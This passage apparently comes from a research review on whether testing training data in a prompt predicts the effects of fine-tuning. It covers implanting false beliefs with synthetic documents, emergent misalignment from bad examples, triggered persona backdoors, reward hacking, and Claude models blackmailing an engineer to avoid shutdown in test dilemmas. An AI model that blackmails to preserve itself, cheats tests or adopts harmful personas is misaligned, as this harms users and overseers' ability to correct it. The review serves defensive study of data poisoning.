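Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on synthetic documents about thousands of other false facts, placing the relevant fact between the same markers before each document. The loss covered only the document, so the model learned to continue as if the marked statement were true. On new facts that appeared only in the prompt, the belief rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. The trained model could therefore treat a new statement in its prompt as existing knowledge without being trained on that statement.

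The resulting belief was still weaker than belief from documents about the fact itself. When a user asked whether the model was sure, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite, the model gave up the belief more often than models trained on 10,000 documents about the single fact. The belief was also weak for events dated after the model's original training data. The model tended to attribute these events to the prompt because it had no earlier knowledge of them.

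Attribution may be harder to remove from more capable models. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 other facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the new ones, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model acted without citing the prompt about 76% of the time after training on 4,000 facts. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that larger models believed implanted documents at least as firmly as smaller ones. If both trends hold, the difference between a claim in a prompt and the same claim in training data will grow with model size, but the evidence for the first trend comes from only one larger model.

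Sutradhar and Roger also used a method that translates a model's internal activations into the words they make more likely. When the original model read a false statement in the prompt, words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up often. In the retrained model, these words came up about as rarely as they did for true statements. This suggests that the training did more than stop the model from mentioning the prompt.

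A further stage used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a statement without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate again, on some tests to the level reached by document training. The evidence from this stage is weaker because it trained the model directly on the measure of success. The model could have learned to hide the source without believing the statement any more than before.

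### Pasting a suspicious document into a prompt

Testing a document in a prompt before adding it to the training data can give a false alarm, because a prompted model can draw conclusions that a trained one would miss. If one article says that Latent made a company's assistant and another says that Latent's assistants answer in German, a capable model with both in its prompt should easily conclude that the company's assistant answers in German. In these experiments, GPT-3 and LLaMA mostly failed to draw such conclusions after training on similar pairs.

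A defender still could not safely ignore the alarm, because other training documents may state the conclusion outright. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, adding conclusions that a model had inferred and written out was enough to close the gap.

The opposite error, in which a harmful document looks harmless when tested in a prompt, is more dangerous. A model may reject a false statement in the prompt or attribute it to the text it was given. After training on thousands of documents that make the same claim, the model may state the claim as fact and defend it. The prompt no longer contains a source to doubt, and training may also have weakened the model's tendency to judge the claim false.

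The test also uses too little text. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to emerge, so a prompt containing one of them is weak evidence of their combined effect.

Training can also have side effects that a prompt cannot reveal. Slocum and colleagues found that their models brought up the implanted subject in answers to only distantly related questions, unless steps were taken to prevent it. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones.

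Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a case in which a prompt would have suggested that the documents were protective when they were harmful. They trained Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat and developed emergent misalignment as a result. Telling the model in an inoculation prompt that cheating was acceptable prevented the misalignment, although the model still cheated.

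They then tried to teach the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults in their tests. The model seemed to have learned this. It described reward hacking favorably, maintained that position in debate and approved of its own cheating. It therefore passed tests much like those Slocum and colleagues used to measure depth of belief.

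Training on the documents did not protect the models from misalignment. On a scale where higher means more misaligned, models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to cheat, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. They also learned to cheat faster. Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model behave worse on one of the tests, but the models trained on the documents still scored higher when that test was excluded.

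Jose and Stastny's explanation is that the documents had to override a link the model already made between cheating and being a bad assistant. Documents worked when they only had to create a new link. In a control experiment, the documents linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those views.

The explanation fits both results, but the prompt and the documents also differed in timing. The inoculation prompt was present at every step while the model was learning to cheat, while the documents could affect the model only through what earlier training had left in its weights. The wording was also similar but not identical. Even so, a defender who had tried the message in a prompt and then checked that the model believed the documents would have expected the documents to make the model safer.

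## The same examples given in a prompt and through fine-tuning

In some respects, examples have more similar effects in a prompt and through fine-tuning than facts do. This may be because an example shows the behaviour directly, whereas a model often has to draw a conclusion from a fact to use it, which trained models often failed to do in the experiments with invented facts. However, several sets of examples that change a model's behaviour through fine-tuning have no effect in a prompt.

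### A comparison with invented languages

Comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning have often favoured one method, for instance by giving it more examples or by stopping fine-tuning too early. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by using formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact grammar. One language consists of strings of digits, in which one building block is either 987 or 87, another is either 31 or 123, and further rules fix the possible orders of the blocks. The languages are new, so no model benefits from having seen them in pretraining. The prompt also needs no instructions, which models might interpret differently.

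Ghosh and colleagues used the same strings for fine-tuning and in prompts. They compared the best result from up to 50 passes of fine-tuning with the best result from prompts that repeated the strings up to 16 times.

They could not simply compare the losses, because a prompted model and a fine-tuned one differ in both their weights and their input. A falling loss can also mislead, since it falls for ungrammatical strings that resemble the grammatical ones. They therefore tested whether a model could tell the two apart. Let $s$ be a random grammatical string, $s'$ a random string with one wrong edit, and $\ell$ the model's loss. The score is

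$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\ell(s) < \ell(s')\big),$$

which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a model that always separates them.

Fine-tuning eventually brought all 18 open models above 0.99, whatever their size. Prompting with up to 32 strings gave much more varied results, with model family averages ranging from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, although prompting came close in three models with about 7 billion parameters.

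That advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on versions of the language with altered grammar. Both methods then did about equally well, and both handled only the smallest change. On a natural-language dataset, fine-tuning did generalize better to new material. Ghosh and colleagues trust this result less, because models may have seen such data before and because the distinction between familiar and new tasks is unclear.

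Prompting was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to which tokens the grammar used. When the same grammar used tokens that were rare in pretraining, the prompted model did worst, while fine-tuning still worked well. A screening test based on prompts could therefore miss a pattern that a model would learn from training, if the pattern appears in unusual tokens.

The most relevant result for prediction is that the two methods only partly agreed on which strings were easy for a model. Their losses were positively correlated, but the correlation stayed below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of strings grew. The methods agreed best when neither had learned much. Some of that early agreement may come from the shared starting point, because a few examples change a model little. Agreement between a short prompt and a brief training run is therefore weak evidence about a long training run.

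These were base models with at most 13 billion parameters, and a grammar of digits has nothing to do with a model's values. Prompting and fine-tuning are also linked, more loosely, on ordinary tasks. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models and found that their scores correlated with the scores of the untuned models prompted with examples. But the tuned models had learned from much more data than the prompts contained.

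### Bad examples in a prompt

Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code, but they could not reproduce it by putting even 256 such examples in the prompt. They found that the effect of fine-tuning grew with the size of the dataset, so 256 examples may have been too few.

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tried other examples on other models. They gave 11 models 16 examples of risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In one example, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education and the reply recommends cryptocurrency instead. After the examples, the prompt contained an unrelated question and a space for the response.

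The test had 48 open-ended questions, but each model skipped those close to the subject of its examples. A model that had seen bad financial advice, for instance, did not get the question about how to make money quickly. GPT-4o scored the alignment of each answer from 0 to 100, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. Two of the researchers checked 136 answers and found that when GPT-4o erred, it was usually too lenient.

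With the examples, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time and Grok 4 6.4%. Without them, the judge flagged only Gemini 3 Pro's advice on keeping a neighbour off a lawn, and its suggestions turned out to be legal, so the examples clearly caused the effect. Afonin and colleagues report a range of 1% to 24% across models and kinds of example, but this leaves out the models that showed no effect, including two Qwen models that gave no misaligned answers after the bad advice.

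False answers in a prompt were enough to make most models give some misaligned answers. Afonin and colleagues took wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and removed those that could directly harm someone. One remaining example states that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. After 16 such examples, eight of nine models gave some misaligned answers, and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro was 24.2%. Even two examples could have an effect. After the one about matadors and another about how much of the brain people use, Gemini 3 Pro answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting that the user gamble their savings at a casino.

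True answers in the same prompt greatly weakened the effect. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 7.9% when three quarters of the examples were false, and 1.6% when half or a quarter were. Random labels in a two-label task also leave about half the examples correct, and often have little effect. In both cases the prompt contains no consistent pattern of wrong answers for the model to continue. A defender who pastes a sample from a mostly clean dataset into a prompt should therefore expect almost no effect, whatever the bad items would do in training.

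Insecure code also failed to misalign any of the four Gemini and Qwen models that Afonin and colleagues tested with 64 examples, so the earlier failure to misalign GPT-4o may be due as much to the code as to the model. They suspect the reason is that the examples contain programs, while the test questions call for ordinary prose. Qwen3 Max, for example, answered a request for help with a hangover by writing a small web application.

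Form matters in fine-tuning too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. Models trained on the code versions were 52.5% less misaligned on average. If a change of form can cut the effect of training by about half, it might completely hide a weaker effect in a prompt.

### Continuing a pattern

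Afonin and colleagues think the misaligned answers come from a conflict between being safe and continuing the pattern in the context, both of which models learn in training. They tested this by adding a short instruction to the prompts that contained falsehoods.

| Model | No added instruction | Put safety first | Put the context first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
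| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

The safety instruction lowered the rate in every model, and the context instruction raised it in all but Grok 4. This supports the explanation, though an instruction to be safe would probably affect safety whether or not the explanation is right. The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence. Of 264 reasoning traces, 67% contained words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". In one case, a good swimmer who had never dived planned to try out scuba equipment in the ocean. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a warning would break the pattern, and then answered that nothing bad would happen.

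Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated the effect of the question-and-answer pattern from the effect of its content. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight harmful answers either as responses in a series of questions and answers or as extracts from documents to consult. The question-and-answer format produced 30 percentage points more misalignment than the documents with financial advice, and almost 32 points more with sports advice. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%, although they contained all the same bad advice word for word.

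A further experiment showed that the effect required both the bad content and a cue to continue it. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to continue the style and attitude of the harmful documents, the rate on questions unrelated to the advice rose from near zero to 54%. The same instruction had no such effect with safe documents of equal length. Question-and-answer formatting alone was not enough either, because the rate stayed at zero when a label described the bad answers as examples to avoid.

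The effect of framing also depends on the model. Grok 4.1 followed harmful financial advice 35% of the time when the advice appeared in its own earlier replies and the user asked it to continue in the same way. When a software tool returned the advice instead, the rate was below 2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents. The code format may not explain why GPT-4o failed to respond, since a newer model from the same company did not respond to bad advice either.

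Training differs from prompting in how the misalignment spreads. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each test question and the training data in the original model's internal activations. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models gave more harmful answers to the closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between distance and harmfulness. With eight bad examples in a prompt, the correlation was +0.43. However, the prompted examples were openly evil answers to general questions, not insecure code, so there was little reason to expect distance from the code to predict their effect. Even so, the fine-tuning result means a defender should include test questions that resemble the training data, since distant questions alone could miss most of the damage.

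### Harmless facts that add up to a person

The examples in a prompt don't have to show bad behaviour. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers with biographical facts about Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. Each fact is harmless and fits many people, but together they identify Hitler. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on such facts can make a model adopt his whole persona.

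The prompted model did the same, and the change was fairly sudden. With about six facts in the prompt, it identified as Hitler in half of its answers to questions about its name, parents and birth. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 on five unrelated questions, which covered subjects such as gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world. The score fell less on a broader set of 38 questions, from 91 to 74, because many of them left little room for the persona to show. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity almost as readily, but its alignment fell less.

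Berczi and colleagues also made the persona depend on a cue. They mixed the biographical facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as that an AI has no birthplace, and put a formatting marker around only the facts. The model then took on the persona when a question had the marker and stayed much closer to the normal assistant when it did not. When they moved the marker to the assistant answers, the behaviour reversed. This resembles a backdoor, but it lasts only as long as the prompt.

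Three other datasets, of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had worked in fine-tuning but had essentially no effect in prompts, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt need to point to a coherent, well-known character, and that a list of birds does not. This is plausible, but it does not explain why fine-tuning works without such a character.

A fuller paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec extends the work to nine personas and 13 models. Models adopted an identity half the time after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless personas produced almost no misalignment, while models that adopted harmful ones expressed the persona's typical views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. Content filters flagged 3% of the prompts made of biographical facts, compared with 24% to 33% of prompts that directly told the model to adopt the persona. A reviewer who checks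 training items one at a time would also have difficulty detecting the harm, because it comes from the items in combination.

### One belief or two mechanisms

Berczi and colleagues concluded that examples in a prompt and fine-tuning seem to act on the same underlying belief about which persona the model should be. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) had treated prompts and direct changes to activations as two ways of updating one belief. Berczi and colleagues extended that account to training.

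Their best evidence comes from setting the two against each other. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, and then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt as counter-examples. If $A$ is the average alignment score, the share of the loss that the counter-examples recovered is

$$\frac{A_{\text{counter-examples}} - A_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{fine-tuned}}}.$$

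After two passes through the training data, the counter-examples reversed 68% of the drop in score, but after five passes they reversed only 14%. If training had lowered the score from 90 to 50 in both cases, the counter-examples would have raised it to about 77 after two passes and about 56 after five.

That is what one would see if training and prompts added evidence to the same total, with more training leaving more to overcome, but also if they worked in different ways and only pushed the final answer in opposite directions. A direct instruction to answer as a normal assistant might weaken the persona too, but that would not show that the instruction and the training had the same effect inside the model.

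Some details fit a simple total less well. In the models with one or two passes of training, the first four to eight counter-examples to the Hitler persona made it more likely. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format made the model draw on its training data before the content could take effect. In a model trained to show the persona only with a marker, counter-examples that had the marker reduced the persona from 60% to zero. Counter-examples without the marker raised it to 72%, so trying to repair such a model with ordinary good examples would have made it slightly worse. Berczi and colleagues can explain this by assuming separate beliefs for marked and unmarked questions.

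### The role-play objection

A model that continues a pattern from its prompt may only be role-playing. One reader of Berczi and colleagues' work tried a similar experiment with 15 facts and found that Llama 3.3 70B often commented on the exercise, describing the person in the facts and guessing at his views instead of speaking as him. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that persona induction through prompts is "largely role-play". In their early experiments, fine-tuned models seemed to hold their personas more deeply.

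This concession weakens the claim that one belief underlies both cases. If a prompted model infers that the user wants it to play Hitler, its belief is about what the user wants. A fine-tuned model that gives the same answers with an empty prompt has no such request to infer.

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports the objection in part. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways. One version had examples in its prompt, two were fine-tuned, and one had only a two-sentence system prompt telling it who it was. All four introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused, while the other three gave harmful advice.

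The system prompt matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of how firmly the model held the identity, though fine-tuning changed its values more on some tests. Lack of training alone can't explain why the model held the identity less firmly when given examples in the prompt, because a direct instruction worked without any training. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted both kinds of prompt. The scores are rough, since most came from eight samples per question, and one fell from 0.80 to zero when a more open question replaced a leading one.

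Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that fine-tuning can be shallow as well. They scored statements with linear probes, like those that Slocum and colleagues applied to implanted facts, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. They tested false statements that a historical figure would have believed. For Darwin, one was that an invisible aether carries light. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. The model answered as the person 98% of the time, but when challenged it defended the person's false beliefs only 14% of the time. Prompts also changed what the model said far more than what the probes measured.

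Fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment had a deeper effect. It raised probe scores for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. A more elaborate form of character training fell between the two on the probes, with a rise of 0.12, but its models defended their claims slightly more often than the misaligned ones did. The comparison is imperfect because the misaligned models were tested on different statements than the historical personas were, and a probe may respond to how familiar a sentence sounds.

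Role-play is therefore a fair description of many prompted personas, but it does not distinguish prompting from training. The content of the training data and the way training proceeds seem to matter at least as much as whether the weights change. The dangerous advice about scuba diving is also just as dangerous to a user if the model was only playing along. The distinction matters more for prediction, because a model that is following a pattern can stop when instructed to in the prompt, as Gemini did when Liu and colleagues added a system message that labeled the harmful examples as untrusted. They tested this message against two kinds of attack, a direct request to continue in the same style and one that claimed a false authority, each with financial and with sports advice. In all four combinations, misalignment fell from between 40% and 56% to zero in 105 answers.

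### What a negative prompt test can rule out

Suppose a defender puts suspicious examples in a prompt, asks 48 questions ten times each and gets no misaligned answers. If the 480 answers were independent, the true rate of misaligned answers would very probably be below about 0.6%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one with more than 95% probability. Ten answers to the same question are not independent, so the upper limit is higher than that. The test is still good evidence that this model will behave well on such questions when its prompt contains these examples in this form, which is useful to a company that plans to use the examples in its prompts.

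A model's response to examples in its prompt is not good evidence of how training on the same examples would affect it. Insecure code misaligned GPT-4o through fine-tuning but had no effect when placed in the prompt. Qwen models hardly responded to bad advice in prompts, yet two that had gone through misalignment fine-tuning gave misaligned answers 10% and 12.6% of the time in Sturgeon and colleagues' checks. The examples about cities, dishes and birds also had an effect only through fine-tuning.

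The value of a negative result depends on how often the test catches examples known to be harmful. Suppose a test comes out negative for 95% of the datasets that would corrupt a model in training, and for all harmless ones. A defender who initially gave a dataset a 10% chance of being harmful should still give it about 9.5% after a negative result. The test may be no better than this with a model such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which did not respond even to plainly harmful advice. It is worth first running the test on some examples known to corrupt models in training.

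How the examples are presented can also hide an effect. In Gemini, a test that pasted them in as a document would have missed the effect almost every time, so a defender should present them as the assistant's own replies and leave out the clean data around them. More examples are not always better, since with financial advice the effect in Gemini was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. Instructing the model to follow the context makes the test more sensitive, but the test then mainly detects harmful content that a reviewer could have found by reading the examples.

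A positive result from testing examples in a prompt deserves more attention, since bad advice and biographical facts changed models' behaviour both in prompts and through fine-tuning. But we can't tell from these studies how often examples that work in a prompt would fail in fine-tuning, because researchers mostly chose examples that had already worked in fine-tuning.

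## Experiments in which descriptions and demonstrations disagree

Suppose a company's assistant answers in English in all its training conversations, but articles in the same training set report that it answers legal questions in German. None of the conversations is about law, so none contradicts the articles. When a user asks about a lease, the model has to generalize either from the demonstrations and reply in English, or from the descriptions and reply in German.

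### Medical questions and a rule with exceptions

Meinke and Evans created this kind of conflict in 2023 with Llama-2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. In their demonstrations, the assistant refused every question about a problem with a body part, such as an infected ear, and started its reply with "Sorry". It answered every question about a problem with an object, such as a broken chair, and started its reply with "Sure".

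Each training run left four of the 16 body parts and four of the 16 objects out of the demonstrations. The descriptions covered only these eight. They were instructions, in up to 200 different wordings, to give advice about two of the body parts and two of the objects, and to refuse for the other four. A model could therefore learn from the demonstrations to refuse all questions about the body, and from the descriptions that hips, for example, are an exception.

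To isolate the effect of the descriptions, Meinke and Evans compared a model $M$, trained on both kinds of data, with a model $D$, trained only on the demonstrations. For a body part or object $x$, let $s$ be $+1$ if the descriptions tell the model to give advice and $-1$ if they tell it to refuse. The direction-adjusted effect is

$$s \cdot \left( \log \frac{p_M(\text{Sure} \mid x)}{p_M(\text{Sorry} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_D(\text{Sure} \mid x)}{p_D(\text{Sorry} \mid x)} \right).$$

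Over 20 runs, the log odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" shifted by an average of 0.58 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in the described direction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.94.

An increase of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by $e^{0.58}$, or about 1.79. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, so the new probability is

$$\frac{1.79/99}{1 + 1.79/99} \approx 1.8\%.$$

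The measured effect would raise a probability of 50% to about 64%. The paper describes it as equivalent to moving from 1% to 3%, but that would take $\log\frac{3/97}{1/99}$, or about 1.12 nats. This is nearly twice the measured effect and above the top of the confidence interval. After training on the demonstrations alone, the model's median probability of answering "Sure" about a body part was 1%, so with the descriptions added it would still refuse almost every time.

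The same shift in log-odds changes a probability more when a model is less certain. In another experiment, Meinke and Evans trained models on short profiles of teachers. In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men, while descriptions said that nearly all teachers in a country missing from the profiles, such as Italy, were women. The descriptions shifted the largest GPT-3 model toward women by 0.52 nats and Llama-2 7B by 1.46. If a model started with a 20% probability that an Italian teacher is a woman, these shifts would raise it to about 30% and 52%. A model that fully followed the descriptions would give about 90%, which would require a shift of 3.58 nats.

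Word matching explains only part of the effect. When the descriptions said "women" instead of "female", the word the profiles used, the effect shrank to 0.35 nats for GPT-3 and 1.06 for Llama-2 7B. Some effect also remained when the question named a country's capital instead of the country.

Meinke and Evans concluded that descriptions influence generalization less than demonstrations do, and found no clear trend with model size. This is a fair reading of their results, but the models are now old. The medical test favoured the demonstrations because Llama-2 7B Chat had already gone through safety training and was probably inclined to refuse medical questions anyway. But it also favoured the descriptions, because they named the body parts in the test questions and there were many more differently worded descriptions than demonstrations.

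### Teaching a model to act on descriptions

Training can affect how much a model acts on a description. Meinke and Evans added descriptions that correctly stated what the demonstrations showed, as evidence that descriptions were reliable. In the teacher experiment, this increased the effect of the other descriptions in all six models, from 0.31 to 0.61 nats in the smallest model. In the medical experiment, it made no clear difference.

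Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they trained small transformers on regression problems with descriptions. Networks trained on descriptions that were about the right task 90% of the time gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even when every test description was right. As a result, these networks got only 60% of the benefit available to an ideal predictor.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, made this kind of preparation a deliberate stage of training. They wrote short Python functions that turn one whole number into another, and tested whether a model could learn to compute a function by training on its code. In the first stage, the model trained on the code of 100 functions, with 30 worked examples of each. In the second, it trained on the code of 100 new functions without examples. After both stages, Qwen3-14B computed the new functions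 correctly 37% of the time without their code in the prompt. Either stage alone produced little or no ability to do this.

After the first stage, training on the code of a function worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of it. This is the basis for the paper's subtitle, that an instruction is worth 100 examples, but the result also required the 3,000 worked examples in the first stage. The code worked more reliably in the prompt than in training. Models learned less from a description in ordinary English than from code, although this gap was smaller in larger models.

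Cook and colleagues also tested misleading demonstrations, using invented variants of well-known ciphers that replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The demonstrations used some shifts, such as 13 places, far more often than others, and GPT-4o trained on them did worse when the shift changed. Training first on other programs and then on the cipher's code gave more even results across shifts. Combining the code with the skewed demonstrations worked best.

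The description corrected what the model took from the demonstrations here but had little effect in the medical experiment. Two likely reasons are the preparation and the kind of disagreement. The cipher's code is consistent with every demonstration and also specifies what to do in the rare cases, whereas the medical descriptions require an exception to a pattern that every demonstration supports.

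### Descriptions that take effect through later demonstrations

*Out-of-Context Abduction* found that descriptions of Axolotl, a chatbot that favours words beginning with a vowel, sped up later training towards its style. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers that described Axolotl and two other chatbots but contained no examples of their replies. They then trained it in seven rounds, each with 50 replies. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in each reply began with a vowel, and in the last, more than 90% did.

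The descriptions made little difference until the fourth round, when the share of words in the model's own replies that started with a vowel jumped to about 50%. A model without the descriptions reached that level only in the last round. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no such difference.

The proposed explanation is that the model recognized the style as Axolotl's and drew on what it had learned about Axolotl. The evidence for this is mixed. When asked its name, the model answered "Axolotl" more often over the first two rounds but less and less often after that, even as its style moved closer to Axolotl's. The comparison model had not received the first round of fine-tuning, so some of the difference could come from the extra training instead of the content of the descriptions. A comparison model trained on descriptions of unrelated chatbots would have ruled this out. The result also covers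 only one behaviour.

The control experiment by Jose and Stastny provides better evidence for the same kind of delayed effect. About 19,000 of their synthetic documents said that models which cheat on programming tests tend to judge actions by their consequences. Training on the documents and learning to cheat together made Llama 3.3 70B reason this way much more often, but neither did so alone.

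A description does not always have its intended effect. The documents in favour of cheating were meant to make the model less misaligned after it learned to cheat, but they made it more misaligned.

### Demonstrations, reasons and documents in Claude's training

Anthropic has compared several kinds of training material on its own models. In tests using fictional dilemmas, earlier Claude models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe what happened when they tried to train this behaviour away in the full report, *Teaching Claude Why*.

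The descriptions and demonstrations in these experiments both favoured good behaviour, but they conflicted with what the models had learned earlier. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude interpreted the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AI. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

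The most direct approach was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. This helped surprisingly little. Demonstrations in which the assistant also discussed its values and ethics worked much better. In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant and asks for advice, for example on whether to weaken human oversight of a power grid's defences. Separately, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well.

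| Training material | Misaligned behaviour in the dilemma tests | Separate automated audit |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of resisting similar temptations, 30 million tokens | From 22% to 15% | No improvement |
| Similar demonstrations with reasons | To about 3%, or about 1% with 85 million tokens | No improvement |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, 3 million tokens | To about 1% | Best overall score of the models compared |
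| Documents about the constitution, with stories | From 65% to 19%, blackmail only | Improved |

The audit matters because training on material that closely resembles a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only supporting evidence.

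Anthropic concluded that teaching principles can be more effective than demonstrations alone, and that combining them seems to work best. Even so, the most efficient material in the table, the advice dataset, consists of demonstrations in which the assistant shows how to respond to a user and explains why. The quality of those explanations was critical. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The stories are also partly demonstrations, since they show an AI acting well while a narrator describes its reasons.

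The result for documents is also hard to compare with the others, because it comes from models that started with a higher rate of misbehaviour and covers only blackmail. Training on a corpus of more than 300 million tokens, about 100 times the size of the advice dataset, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. Documents may still be useful in ways this test doesn't measure. In a smaller Claude model, their benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

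In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the form of the information, turning documents about Claude's values into conversations in which a user asked about the topic and the assistant answered. Models trained on the original documents remembered the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations, but were only slightly better on open-ended questions. Both versions stated what Claude values, so the experiment did not compare descriptions with demonstrations.

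The closest thing to a direct conflict in this work paired a system prompt telling the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals with a reply in which it behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues report that adding this prompt during training lowered misalignment further. It works like inoculation prompting in reverse, because the prompt makes a good reply less likely at first, so training has to push the model harder towards it. If the model had learned the instruction as a description of itself, it should have become more ruthless.

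### Why prompt conflicts do not predict the winner

Camassa and Shiller found that when an instruction and examples conflict in a prompt, the outcome varies greatly between models. Goworek and Dubossarsky note that a model's general ability, as measured by standard benchmarks, does not predict well whether it will follow the examples.

Even if descriptions or demonstrations consistently prevailed in prompts, the same one might not prevail in training. In the theory of Tong and colleagues, examples can overcome a fixed instruction because each example adds evidence while the instruction counts only once. But a developer or an attacker can fill a training set with thousands of documents that describe the same behaviour, and each contributes its own gradient steps. On the other hand, a trained model has to connect the description with its own behaviour, and Cook and colleagues' models needed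 a separate stage of training to do this.

Nguyen and colleagues' calculations show why the number of examples a description is worth would vary even for an ideal learner. The figures below show how many extra examples each description is worth when the learner must infer five hidden numbers.

| Description | Worth before any examples | Worth after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very specific and fully reliable | 106 | 103 |
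| Equally specific, with a 10% chance of being about the wrong task | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Reliable, but covers only three of the five numbers | 3.2 | 44 |

The doubtful description becomes more valuable as examples are added because they help show whether it describes the right task. In an experiment with no examples, it would be far less valuable than the reliable description, but with 100 examples the two would be fairly close. These figures are for prompts and an ideal predictor, so they don't show how many examples a description is equivalent to in training. But there is no reason to expect the relationship to be simpler under gradient descent.

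The training experiments differ in ways that could change how descriptions and demonstrations rank. Kutasov and colleagues compared a few million tokens of advice with hundreds of millions of tokens of documents, so the total effect and the effect per token could favour different materials. It can also be unclear which material is closer to the test. Meinke and Evans's descriptions named the body part being tested but looked nothing like a conversation, while their demonstrations matched the test's format but concerned other body parts.

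Prior knowledge also matters, because Jose and Stastny's documents could create a new link but not override an old one. The choice of test can also decide the result, since the demonstrations with reasons did very well on the dilemmas but badly on the audit.

Cook and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is the fairest comparison, because the code and the examples taught the same function, the function was new to the model, and both models had the same preparation. The resulting figure of about 100 examples applies to short programs and to models already trained to turn code into behaviour. An article about an assistant's habits is much vaguer than a program, and most models have had no such training with articles about themselves.

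## Internal measurements and theories of learning in context and in weights

An instruction and a set of examples can lead a model to the same answer through different internal computations. If instructions and examples work differently within a prompt, a finding about one is weak evidence about the other. Theories of in-context learning are relevant to whether findings about prompts also apply to learning in weights, because some of them treat reading a prompt as a kind of training.

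### Finding a task in the activations

Each attention layer in a transformer has multiple heads, which collect information from earlier positions and add their output to the activations at the current position. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) proposes that a small set of heads carries the information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The method for extracting this information can be illustrated with the task of naming a country's capital.

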